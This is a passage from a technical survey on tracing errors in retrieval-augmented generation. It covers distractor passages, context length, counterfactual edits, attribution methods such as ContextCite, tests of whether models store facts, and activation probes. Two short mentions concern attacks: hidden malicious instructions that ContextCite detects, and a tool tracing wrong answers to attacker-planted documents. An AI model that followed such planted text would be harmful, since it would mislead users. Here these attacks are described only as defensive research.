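Coverage kept rising as passages were added, but the answers were best with three. A looser score based on shared words also peaked at three passages. Someone who judged this retriever by its coverage would choose five passages and then attribute the extra errors to the generator.

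Muthyam thinks the additional text overloaded the model, and mentions that the software may also have cut off some prompts. Truncation seems at least as likely an explanation. The generator was FLAN-T5-base, a small and old model, and the software truncated its input at 512 tokens. Because the question came after the passages, a long prompt could have lost part of the question. The individual results are also too erratic to fit a gradual overload. With 140-token passages, the pipeline gave 26.0% exact answers when it fetched four passages and 45.4% when it fetched five.

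Muthyam also tested noise by giving each retrieved passage a 10, 20 or 30% chance of being replaced with a random one. From the lowest to the highest noise level, the shared-word score fell by 19%, and the share of questions for which the pipeline found the right source fell by 21%. The lost evidence could therefore explain the whole decline in the score. To test whether irrelevant passages are themselves harmful, an experimenter has to add them without removing any of the retrieved passages.

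### Long inputs without distraction

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, separated the effect of the input's length from that of its content. They took short problems in maths, general knowledge and programming that models usually solve, and put up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays between the evidence at the beginning and the question at the end. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question word for word. With the longest inputs, Llama-3.1-8B recited both perfectly for 970 of 1,000 general knowledge problems, but its accuracy on those problems fell by 24.2%.

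The researchers then removed possible causes one at a time. They first replaced the essays with blank spaces, which left almost nothing to distract the model, but accuracy still fell. Next, they moved the evidence to just before the question, with the blank spaces in front of both. Accuracy fell by up to 20% for Llama and up to 17% for Mistral-7B, another small model. In the last test, they put the evidence back at the beginning and blocked the network from reading the filler, so only the distance between the evidence and the question changed. Llama's score for adding three numbers from a list still dropped from 97% to 47%.

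Earlier research found that models often overlook evidence in the middle of a long input, an effect known as "lost in the middle". Du and colleagues placed the evidence at the beginning or near the end, where models should use it best, and performance still fell as inputs got longer. Moving the best passage to the top of the prompt may help, but it doesn't fully prevent this drop.

The evidence is much weaker for larger models. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost seven points on maths problems, one on general knowledge and none on adding numbers, while Gemini 2.0 gained six points on maths problems. Claude appears to have lost 68 points on general knowledge, but its reported scores for adding numbers and for programming are identical at every length, which looks like a copying error. The researchers also didn't test whether these three models could recite the evidence. All three models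 are now old, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown.

Even for the small models, the recitation test shows only that a model can find the evidence when asked to repeat it, and the model may not find it when asked to solve the problem. In a simple repair, Du and colleagues had the model recite the evidence first, then solve the problem in a new, short prompt that contained only what it had recited. On maths problems with about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. Some of the gain came from the extra step itself, since accuracy also rose from 70.6% to 76.2% without the essays.

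In a RAG pipeline, an engineer could get a similar benefit by having the retriever return less text. If that fixed the answer, the error would count as a retrieval error under the repair test, even though the generator had received the evidence before the change.

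## Changing the passages to see whether the answer follows

Supplying or withholding documents shows whether retrieval affects an answer, but not whether the model took the answer from a particular passage. To test that, an experimenter can change a fact in the passage and ask the question again. Suppose the question is which river runs through George Eliot's birthplace. A retrieved passage gives her birthplace as Nuneaton, and the model correctly answers "the Anker". The experimenter then replaces "Nuneaton" with "Whitby", which stands on the River Esk. If the answer changes to "the Esk", the model used the passage. If it stays "the Anker", the model probably relied on stored knowledge. The model may also give a third answer. Researchers call the edited passage a counterfactual context.

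The usual practice is to start with questions that the model answers correctly from the unedited passage, then count how often it gives the substitute answer (*p_s*), the original answer (*p_o*) or something else. The memorization ratio compares the first two:

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Here are two imaginary models, each tested on 100 such questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
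| Substitute answer | 60 | 30 |
| Original answer | 20 | 10 |
| Something else | 20 | 60 |
| Memorization ratio | 25% | 25% |

Model B follows the edited passage half as often as Model A, but both models have the same ratio because the ratio leaves out the third kind of answer.

### From swapped names to degrees of influence

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues automated these swaps and introduced the ratio. Their software replaced each mention of the answer with another person, place, organization, date or number of the same type. In one edited passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. They mainly tested T5, an early language model they had trained to answer questions from a passage. It rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time. A version trained on general questions still gave the original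 answer in up to 20% of cases, and a version trained on news questions did so in up to 75%.

The model kept its original answers more often when it had been trained on less relevant passages. If a generator ignores a good passage, the fault may therefore lie in a weak retriever that supplied its training passages.

Longpre and colleagues read 40 answers of the third kind, which matched neither the original nor the substitute, and found that about a fifth were one of those two in different words. Nearly half appeared nowhere in the passage. When an edited passage gave "Chile" as the meaning of "El Pollo Loco", the model answered "the oiled bird". They also tried swaps that changed no facts, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter", and the model still gave a third answer at least 15% of the time. Some of the effect of any swap may therefore come from disturbing the text, so a swap that keeps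 the facts the same is a useful control.

*Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) changed the answer in all the retrieved passages instead of just one. Models then rarely gave their stored answers, as long as the retriever usually found the evidence.

Counting changed answers misses shifts in probability that are too small to change the answer. Suppose an edit raises the probability of "Whitby" from 1% to 40% and lowers that of "Nuneaton" from 95% to 55%. The model still answers "Nuneaton", although the passage had a large effect. Graded measures use these probabilities directly. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, scored 31 open models by the text they wrote and also by which of two candidate answers they gave the higher probability. The two sets of results correlated almost perfectly for how often models kept the stored answer (0.98) but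 less well for how often they followed the passage (0.73). The second correlation was lower mainly because models sometimes wrote a third answer, which a comparison of two candidates can't record.

### When current models follow the passage

Most current models follow a false statement if nothing else in the prompt competes with it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) put one false sentence before each of 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. In a second test, the model answered first and then received the same sentence, attributed to a new source that disagreed. In a third test, on 100 questions, the model was told to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

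| Model | Sentence alone (%) | After answering first, obscure subjects (%) | After answering first, famous subjects (%) | Told to use its own knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99 | 95 | 72 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 95 | 71 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98 | 96 | 95 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96 | 64 | 43 | 71 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85 | 85 | 54 | 51 |

The instruction mattered most. When told to use only the document, all five models gave the false answer essentially every time. Gemini seems unable to ignore a passage unless instructed to.

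The subject's popularity also made a difference once a model had stated its own answer, but this is hard to interpret. Without any document, the models got only 40–62% of the questions right, and Jeripity Venkata kept the questions they got wrong in the test. A model that gives up a wrong guess isn't choosing a passage over a stored fact. Models presumably know more about famous subjects, so part of the gap between famous and obscure subjects may only reflect which facts the models had stored. The second test may also measure a tendency to stand by an earlier statement.

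Popularity predicts less in other experiments. Fouilhé and colleagues gave 31 models false capitals, such as London for Poland. In 17 of the models, the false capitals clearly had less effect for countries that people write about often. The two largest Qwen3 models didn't show this relationship. They may have seen even the obscure countries often enough to store their capitals firmly.

Whether a fact changes over time may also predict whether a model follows the passage. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that this predicted models' responses better than popularity did. It used a "coherent persuasion score", a graded measure of how far a conflicting passage moves a model's answers. Passages moved models less on facts that change or that people dispute, which is unfortunate because retrieval should help most with changing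 facts. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when estimating change by the number of edits to each subject's Wikidata entry. But those questions concerned stable facts, and the count included edits to unrelated parts of the entry.

The plausibility of an edit also affects whether the answer follows it. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) first identified a model's stored answer, then gave the model a passage that agreed with it, a plausible contradiction or an implausible one. For a question about the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, the plausible contradiction attributed them to Mars's gravity and the implausible one to a dance party. When GPT-5.2 had to answer from its own knowledge, it scored 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an implausible one. When it had to use only the passage, it still scored about 31 percentage points lower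 with an implausible passage than with an agreeing one.

GPT-5.5 had little trouble following either instruction in Jeripity Venkata's test. It is a newer model, but the tests also differ, and a single sentence is probably less persuasive than a full passage.

Choosing substitutes at random can produce absurd edits. One of Jeripity Venkata's sentences named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American politician Rand Paul. Llama rejected 60 of the sentences when given them alone, mostly because they contradicted a correct answer it had stored, but sometimes because the claim was impossible. Excluding those 60 questions roughly halved the effect of popularity on Llama, though the effect remained significant.

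Small changes in wording can reverse a result. Fouilhé and colleagues stated a false capital in the prompt and then asked for the capital in a plain question-and-answer format. Qwen3-14B never gave the true one. When the prompt instead continued "Of course, the capital of Poland is", or the same phrase with another country, the model gave the true capital 95% of the time. These tests used raw text and limited answers to ten tokens, which differs from how the models would run in a chat product. Still, one prompt is not enough to establish how much a model relies on its passages.

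The text around the false statement also affects how often models follow it. Expanding the statement into a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made all 31 models follow it more often, by a median of 19 percentage points. Placing unrelated text about plant cells between the statement and the question had no consistent effect. With this text added, Pythia-2.8B, an older model, followed the statement 93% of the time instead of 29%, while Qwen3-4B followed it less often, by 28 percentage points.

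### Finding the passage behind an answer

An edit tests a passage that someone already suspects. When the prompt contains dozens of passages, the experimenter first needs to find the one that mattered. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, do this by removing many random combinations of sentences:

1. The model answers the question with the full text, and the experimenter keeps that answer fixed.
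2. The software removes each sentence with a probability of one half and computes how probable the original answer is with what remains. It repeats this with new random selections.
3. It fits a simple model that predicts this probability from the sentences present. The weight of each sentence is its score.

The simple model is linear in the log-odds of the original answer:

$$\log\frac{p(v)}{1-p(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

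Here *v_i* is 1 if sentence *i* is present and 0 if not, and *p(v)* is the probability of the original answer with that selection. Lasso, the fitting method, sets most weights to zero, because a few sentences usually account for an answer. In one example, 32 random removals were enough to score 98 sentences.

Removing one sentence at a time is simpler, but like the but-for test, it fails when either of two sentences would be enough. Suppose the model answers "the Sherbourne" after reading two passages that each connect Eliot with Coventry. These are invented figures, with the best linear fit in the last column:

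| Passages kept | Probability of "the Sherbourne" (%) | Log-odds | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 88 | 2 | 3 |
| First only | 88 | 2 | 1 |
| Second only | 88 | 2 | 1 |
| Neither | 12 | −2 | −1 |

Removing either passage alone changes nothing, so both would score zero. The linear model gives each a weight of 2 because its data include runs with both missing. Its predictions are off by 1 in every row, since a sum can't represent "either is enough", but it identifies the right passages. The Shapley value is also 2 for each. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) reports a failure of this kind and treats one-at-a-time removal as reasonable only when computation is limited.

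Other researchers have reduced the computation that one-at-a-time removal requires. *AttriBoT* (2024) uses a smaller model to discard unpromising passages first. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) estimate the effect of removing each token. The number of model runs they need depends on the accuracy required, not on prompt length. Their guarantee assumes that the combined effects of groups of tokens shrink quickly as the groups get larger. They point out that methods like ContextCite have no such guarantee and can fail when parts of the text interact.

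These methods are useful for explaining errors because they look for what caused an answer, whether or not it supports the answer. For example, a passage may correctly state that Eliot went to school in Coventry, and the model may misread it as giving her birthplace. A search for supporting evidence would find nothing, but removing the passage would make the wrong answer less likely. In tests with malicious instructions hidden in the text, ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time.

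The method can also score a single statement in a longer answer, but it keeps the model's earlier text fixed. If the model has already written that Eliot came from Coventry, scoring only "the Sherbourne" will probably point to the passage on Coventry's river. To find the passage that caused the error, the experimenter has to score the earlier statement.

A wrong answer may come from one of many texts in the collection. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that traces wrong answers to texts planted by an attacker. The tool works down the retriever's ranking in batches, gives each batch to the generator and checks whether the wrong answer comes back. It stops once enough batches have produced a different answer, then scores each text by its similarity to the question and its influence on the wrong answer. The method assumes that planted text caused the error.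 If the model's stored knowledge caused it, the generator might keep giving the same wrong answer whichever batch it receives.

Stored knowledge makes the other methods' scores harder to interpret too. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, trained models on a set of cybersecurity documents, then gave them passages from those documents mixed with passages based on unseen ones. They adapted four methods, including ContextCite and AttriBoT, to identify which passages came from the training documents. The best result was 52% correct, where guessing would give 50%. None of the methods was designed for this, so the poor results may be partly due to how the researchers converted scores into labels. Still, removing a passage may change nothing if the model has already learned its content, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the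 passage is irrelevant.

### From influence to blame

Even if a model's answer clearly changes when a passage is edited, that doesn't establish what caused an earlier error. Suppose the model answers "the Sherbourne", and the suspected cause is the passage about Eliot's schooldays in Coventry. The experimenter changes "Coventry" to "Whitby" in that passage in one run and removes the passage in another.

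| Answer after the edit | Answer after removal | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The Esk | The Anker | The passage misled the model |
| The Esk | The Sherbourne | The passage can steer the model, but the error would have happened without it |
| The Sherbourne | The Sherbourne | Stored knowledge or another passage caused the error |
| The Sherbourne | The Anker | The passage brought Coventry to mind without supplying the name |

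Editing the passage has the same result in the first two rows, so it can't distinguish them. In the second row, the passage and the model's stored knowledge may each have been enough to produce the error on its own.

When a passage agrees with what the model has stored, the answer is the same whichever source the model used. Editing the passage to contradict the stored knowledge shows which source the model follows when the two conflict. But the model may have used its stored knowledge in the original run and followed the passage in the edited run only because of the conflict.

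An answer that follows the edit also doesn't show that the model overrode a stored fact, because the model may not have had one. Fouilhé and colleagues checked for this by asking for the same facts without first giving a false statement. GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models couldn't name the author of any book in the test, so their failure to give the true author after a false statement doesn't show whether they would rely on the prompt or on stored knowledge if the two conflicted.

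### Measures that avoid editing

Changing a fact in a photograph is harder than swapping a name in a text. Carragher, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Memorization and Retriever Performance in Retrieval-Augmented Vision-Language Models*, therefore propose two indirect measures for models that answer questions from retrieved images:

- The unsupported correctness rate is the share of right answers among questions for which the retriever found none of the correct sources.
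- The parametric proxy rate is accuracy with randomly chosen wrong sources divided by accuracy with the correct ones. A value near 1 means that the sources hardly matter.

When GPT-4o chose its own sources, it found none of the correct ones for 401 questions and still answered 104 of them correctly, an unsupported correctness rate of 0.26. Its parametric proxy rate was 0.32. Training on the task raised the parametric proxy rate of Qwen2 from 0.53 to 0.77, which suggests that it had learned to answer without using the right images.

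The results contradict the assumption behind both measures, that a source not labelled as correct can't contain the answer. Qwen2's unsupported correctness rate was 0.26 with random sources and 0.44 with the best retriever, but a better retriever shouldn't make a model answer more questions from stored knowledge. Carragher and colleagues conclude that the sources not labelled as correct often contained enough evidence to answer.

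Guessing is another problem. About 62% of the questions in the dataset have yes-or-no answers, so a model that guessed on those and got every other question wrong would still be right about 31% of the time.

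## Testing whether the model holds the missing fact

Suppose an engineer asks a model where George Eliot was born, gives it no documents, and gets the wrong answer "Coventry". This closed-book test can't show whether the model never stored the fact or stored it but failed to recall it.

Researchers therefore look for other signs of the fact. They give the model a longer cue, let it reason first, supply the beginning of the answer, or read the network's internal activity. Each method defines a stored fact differently, so the same fact can count as stored under one method and missing under another.

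### Ten questions for each fact

The largest test of this kind is WikiProfile, the set of 2,150 Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues used to measure storage and recall. A language model extracted the facts from the introductions of Wikipedia pages and wrote ten questions about each one. It discarded a fact if a web search suggested that any of its questions had more than one right answer. For Eliot's birthplace, six of the ten might look like this:

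| Task | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The start of her biography, cut off after "was born in" | Storage |
| Question in context | The same text, followed by "Where was George Eliot born?" | Storage |
| Direct question, in two wordings | "In which town was George Eliot born?" | Recall |
| Reverse question, in two wordings | "Which Victorian novelist was born in Nuneaton?" | Recall |

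The other four are multiple-choice versions of the direct and reverse questions.

Thirteen models answered every question eight times with reasoning and eight times without. The score *g(q)* is the share of right answers among those that an automatic grader could mark as clearly right or wrong, and a model passes a task if its score is above 0.5. For a fact *f* with cued tasks *E_f* and plain questions *Q_f*, the definitions are:

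$$\text{stored: } \exists\, q \in E_f,\ g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{known: } \forall\, q \in Q_f,\ g(q) > 0.5$$

A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of the two cued tasks, but as known only if the model passes all four plain questions. Calderon and colleagues always test storage without letting the model reason, because it might work the fact out from other facts.

| Share of all facts (%) | Stored | Known without reasoning | Known only with reasoning | Stored but not known either way |
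|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

Even the strongest models have a wide gap between storage and recall.

Calderon and colleagues report figures suggesting that larger Gemma models recall a larger share of the facts they store. Without reasoning, the smallest model recalled 6% of its stored facts, and the largest recalled 47%. Yet the researchers also conclude from these models that making a model larger increases what it stores without necessarily improving recall.

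### How the definitions widen the gap

A fact counts as stored if the model passes at least one of two tasks, and as known only if it passes all four, so there would be a gap between the two rates even if the cues were useless. Suppose a model passes each task, cued or not, 90% of the time, independently of the others. Then 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts would count as stored and 0.9⁴ = 66% as known. GPT-5's figures, 95% and 62%, are close to these.

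In practice, a model that passes one task about a fact is more likely to pass the others, which reduces this effect. If it always passed or failed all six together, there would be no gap.

The published figures allow a partial check for GPT-5. Among the facts it had stored, it passed both direct questions for 82.9% and both reverse questions for 74%. Dividing the known facts by the stored ones shows that it passed all four questions for about 65%. The other shares follow by subtraction:

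| GPT-5 without reasoning | Share of stored facts (%) |
|---|---|
| Passed all four questions | 65 |
| Failed only in the reverse direction | 18 |
| Failed only in the direct direction | 9 |
| Failed in both directions | 8 |

GPT-5 fails to recall 35% of the facts it has stored, by WikiProfile's definition. The figure falls to 17% if only the direct questions are counted, which ask for the same answer as the cued tasks. But this still compares a measure that requires two passes with one that requires a single pass. It would be fairer to compare the question in context with the same question without the context, and WikiProfile contains both.

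Some reverse failures may not be failures of recall. A network can store the link from Eliot to Nuneaton without storing a usable link from Nuneaton to Eliot. Calderon and colleagues argue that both links exist, because models do about as well on reverse multiple-choice questions as on direct ones. But multiple choice puts the answer in the prompt. In one question, the model must pick the band that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again. The right answer, Love and Money, is among the options, so a model that has stored only the link from Love and Money to its bassist can use it to check that option. The wording of the question also practically rules out another option, Friends Again.

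The same arithmetic affects the paper's finding about rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro stored 99.5% of the facts from the most viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least viewed fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it knew 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that models store rare facts but struggle to recall them. But a model that passed each task independently, 96% of the time for popular facts and 89% for rare ones, would store 99.8% and 98.8% and know 85% and 63%. A wide gap in recall and a narrow gap in storage can therefore arise simply because rare facts are harder on every task.

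Two results suggest the storage test measures something real. Frontier models still counted as storing nearly all the facts when the researchers raised the pass mark from 0.5 to 0.99, so lucky samples can't explain the high scores. In models trained to reason, reasoning also recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that didn't count as directly known, compared with 5–20% of the unstored facts. But part of this difference also comes from how the test classifies facts, since a stored fact may need only one more pass to count as known and an unstored one usually needs several.

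### When the cue gives the answer away

A cued task can also overestimate what the model has stored if the model can infer the answer from the text. For example, Eliot's biography might mention that her father managed the Arbury Hall estate. A model that knows the estate is in Nuneaton could complete the sentence about her birth without having stored her birthplace.

WikiProfile's cues are typically about 100 words long. To prevent models from inferring the answer from the cue, it relies mainly on a language model instructed to reject answers that are easy to guess. The examples in those instructions are fairly lenient. In one, the accepted answer is "Hot Country Songs", the chart on which sixteen of a country singer's singles appeared, which a model could guess without having read about the singer. In another, the accepted answer is "first modern Olympics", the event a stadium in Athens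 hosted, even though the instructions describe the location as a hint.

The smallest Gemma passed a cued task for only 14% of the facts, so most answers can't be easy to guess from the text alone. But a frontier model has more background knowledge to guess with. Testing storage without reasoning prevents the model from inferring the answer in writing, but not from inferring it inside the network. Running the same tasks on similar facts from after the model's training data ended would be a useful control, because any passes would have to come from inference or luck.

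Each guessed fact that the model then fails to recall counts as a recall failure, although the model never had it.

### Why reasoning brings facts out

If a model gets a fact wrong without reasoning but right with it, the fact was probably stored. The filler experiment in *Thinking to Recall* by Gekhman and colleagues supports this, since repeating "Let me think." improved accuracy without giving the model any information from which to infer the answer.

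The filler sentence helped less when it appeared only once, so the gain didn't come just from switching the model into its reasoning mode. On one set of questions, results improved as the filler grew to about 2,000 tokens, then declined.

To test the effect of related facts, the researchers extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning switched off. The model did better with these facts than with filler of similar length. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, it first gave a wrong name but answered correctly once it had a list of the earlier kings.

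Gekhman and colleagues also checked whether the facts in the reasoning were true. On one set of questions, the model answered correctly in 41.4% of runs whose stated facts were all true and in 26.4% of runs with at least one false fact. On another set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions may produce both false facts and wrong answers, so they also compared runs of the same question. They fitted a line predicting each question's success rate with false facts from its success rate without them. The slopes were 0.84 and 0.86, and they interpret a slope below 1 as evidence that false facts make a correct answer less likely.

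Noise alone can produce a slope below 1. If false facts made no difference, the questions' true success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and each question had ten runs without false facts (the minimum the researchers allowed), the expected slope would be about 0.83. More runs per question would bring it closer to 1, so false facts may still do some harm, but the slope is weak evidence for it. Planting a false fact in the reasoning and generating the answer again would be a more direct test.

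Reasoning can also produce a right answer by making the model's guesses more varied. When Calderon and colleagues asked the larger Gemma models to reason step by step, the models were more likely to be right at least once in eight attempts but less likely to be right nearly every time. The models trained to reason improved on both measures. An engineer should therefore repeat the test and check whether the model is consistently right.

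### Supplying the first token

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) used a much smaller cue. They started the model's response with the first token of the right answer and let the model finish it. They tested 16 open models, with 270 million to 72 billion weights, on three sets of English questions. Their main results leave out one-token answers, because the cue would be the whole answer.

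Giving each model the first token of the correct answer corrected between a fifth and a half of its errors, and 40–50% in all but the three weakest models. Giving a random first token lowered accuracy in every model. The correct token fixed about two-thirds of the errors when it had been the model's second to fifth choice, but under a third when it had ranked below the top thousand.

The cue may also reveal part of the answer. If the first token were "Nun", a model could complete it as "Nuneaton" simply because few English towns begin that way. Sok and colleagues investigated this in three ways.

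They first checked whether the right beginning was already among the model's likeliest first tokens (those that together held 95% of the probability). It was for 43% of the errors by Llama 3.1 8B, and the cue corrected 54% of these. The cue corrected 40% of the remaining errors, while trying all of the model's own likely beginnings produced a right answer for only 25% of them. The cue therefore produced right answers that the model's own likely beginnings didn't, either by helping the model recall stored facts or by helping it guess.

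Sok and colleagues then let the model reason without a cue. The model was right at least once in 16 attempts on 77% of the errors that the cue had corrected, compared with 59% of all errors. They treat one success in 16 as a sign that the fact is stored, and attribute this criterion to Calderon and colleagues. But WikiProfile's criterion excludes reasoning and requires most of the answers to be right. One success in 16 could easily be a lucky guess.

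The third and most careful check pairs questions that have the same type of answer and swaps the first tokens of those answers. For example, a model asked which city hosted the 1900 Olympics might receive "P" for Paris in one run and "L" for London in another. The researchers used only questions for which the right first token wasn't among the model's own candidates, and compared tokens to which the model had assigned about equal probability. If the token were only a hint, the model should continue from either one with equal confidence. Across four models, confidence was higher after the right token for 60–67% of questions, compared with 50% expected by chance.

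This shows that the models had some information connecting the question to its answer, but not necessarily the fact itself. A model that associates 1900 with the world's fair in Paris might prefer "P" without having stored where the Olympics took place. The result is also weak evidence about any single error, because a model with no relevant information would still prefer the right token half the time.

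### Training a model to reach its facts

If recall is the problem, further training might improve it without adding new facts. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) trained the open model GPT-OSS-20B on trivia questions. The training rewarded right answers but never showed them to the model, so it could only strengthen answers the model sometimes produced itself.

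| Right answers (%) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (same source as the training questions) | 60.1 | 70.0 |
| Natural Questions | 30.7 | 34.9 |
| HotpotQA | 25.5 | 27.6 |
| SimpleQA | 3.5 | 4.1 |

The SimpleQA gain wasn't statistically significant. The gains on Natural Questions and HotpotQA are better evidence of improved recall than the larger gain on TriviaQA, where the model could have picked up facts or habits specific to trivia. The trained model's reasoning didn't look clearly better, and the model often just stated the right answer sooner. Ma and Hewitt acknowledge that the model may sometimes only be guessing more accurately.

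### Errors on facts the model usually gets right

In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024), Simhi, Herzig and colleagues had three small open models answer each question six times to separate missing facts from other errors. They classified a fact as missing if a model was never right and as known if it was always right. They set aside mixed results, which may include many of the errors an engineer wants to explain.

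They then changed the prompt for the known facts. The models got 4–24% of them wrong, depending on the model, the questions and the prompt change. The most damaging change was to put three other questions with wrong answers (such as helium for the element with the symbol H) before the new one. Even an instruction to be "entirely factual and precise" caused errors. Llama 3.1 8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but after this instruction it named the Arctic fox.

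The distinction did predict which errors a better prompt could fix. Adding an instruction to be factual regardless of any issues in the text corrected 9–51% of the errors on known facts but only 1–3% of those on missing facts. It also corrected 17–34% of the errors that a nearly identical instruction had caused, which suggests that almost any change to the prompt might reverse many of these errors.

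The labels don't carry over from one model to another. When two models held the same facts, they mostly gave wrong answers about different ones. The labels also depend on the test, because a model that never produces a fact in six attempts might still produce it after one of WikiProfile's long cues.

### Reading the fact from the network

With an open model, researchers can also look for a fact in the activations, the numbers that the network computes while it processes text. They do this with a probe, a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from those numbers. A probe for right answers takes four steps:

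1. The researchers run the model on questions paired with possible answers, such as Eliot's birthplace with "Nuneaton" and with "Coventry", and record the activations.
2. They label each pair as right or wrong.
3. They fit a classifier, usually a weighted sum of the activations, that predicts the label.
4. They test it on questions that were not used for training.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used such a probe to look for hidden knowledge, meaning facts that a model's activations reveal but its outputs don't. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on about 1,700 questions. Each model produced 1,000 answers to each question, and the researchers added the right answer if it was missing. They measured knowledge by comparing every right answer *a* in the set *A* with every wrong answer *b* in the set *B*:

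$$K = \frac{1}{|A|\,|B|} \sum_{a \in A} \sum_{b \in B} \mathbb{1}\,[S(a) > S(b)]$$

*S* is any method of scoring answers, and *K* is the share of pairs of right and wrong answers in which the right one scores higher. One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW also has an engine called the B58.

| Answer | Right? | Probability of writing it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
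| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The model assigns the right answer a higher probability in three of them, so *K* is 0.375, while the probe scores the right answer higher in all eight.

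The best method based on the model's outputs was to show the model an answer, ask whether the answer was right and read the probability of "True". Across all the questions, the probe's *K* was on average 40% higher than that method's (57% higher for Gemma and 14% for Llama).

For 9% of questions, the model never wrote the right answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong one. The figure was 7.2% when the right answer also had to have a probability below 1%. Comparing these figures with chance would help, because a probe that scored answers at random would rank one right answer above four wrong ones a fifth of the time, though most questions presumably had many more wrong answers.

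Calderon and colleagues suggest that some hidden knowledge may just be ordinary stored knowledge that needs a better prompt. *Thinking to Recall* offers some support, since reasoning led a model to correct answers that it almost never gave without reasoning. A model may therefore still be able to produce a fact that doesn't appear in any of 1,000 direct answers.

Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge as hidden if a probe does better than every possible method based on outputs, but they could test only three such methods. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) argues that most apparently hidden knowledge is visible in the output scores. When models had to judge whether statements were valid, the difference between their scores for "yes" and "no" ranked the statements almost as well as a probe did. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the probe's advantage was 0.076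 in a model with 0.6 billion weights and 0.008 in one with 8 billion. The models often gave wrong verdicts because they were biased towards one of the two answers, and correcting this bias with a single number fixed most of the problem.

This is a different task from recalling facts, and *Inside-Out* had already included a similar method. The paper's other result may be a more serious objection. When models wrote their own answers, a classifier using ten surface features of the answer matched or outperformed the probes on new kinds of data. Some probes may therefore detect what right answers tend to look like.

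### What a probe's success can mean

A probe can score well by memorising labels, because a classifier with enough parameters can learn almost any set of them. In a control task, researchers give each answer a random but fixed label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. If the probe does nearly as well on the random labels as on the real ones, its success reflects its ability to memorise and is little evidence about the network.

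A second control is a classifier that sees only the text. *Structured but Silent* (2026) compared such classifiers with probes that read which capabilities a request calls for, such as access to outside information. On requests with misleading wording, the probes were right 79% of the time and the text classifiers about 62%.

Another control is to train the probe on a different model's activations. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) trained probes on a model's own activations and on those of other models to predict whether the first model would answer correctly. If both kinds of probe work equally well, they are probably detecting how hard the question is. On questions where the models' results differed, probes trained on the model's own activations predicted better for facts but not for mathematics. This suggests that a model's activations contain some information about which facts that particular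 model can recall.

It is harder to tell a missing fact from a failure to recall one. Simhi and colleagues trained a probe to sort answers into three groups, which were correct answers, errors on known facts and errors on missing facts. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. The probe was right about 50% of the time for most kinds of prompt and 60–70% of the time for prompts containing wrong answers, which is too unreliable for attributing individual errors.

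Even a reliable probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one probe to predict the right option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The first was right more often than the model, and the second predicted the model's choice with an accuracy that often exceeded 90%. The activations therefore seem to contain both the right answer and the wrong one the model is about to give. But the first probe was trained on the right answers to many similar questions, so it may have combined clues in a way that the model never does.

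If a probe decodes "Nuneaton" from the model's activations while the model outputs "Coventry", the later layers may be able to use the fact but fail to, or they may be unable to use it. Finding out which requires changing the activations and seeing whether the answer changes.

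## Causal tracing and other interventions inside the network

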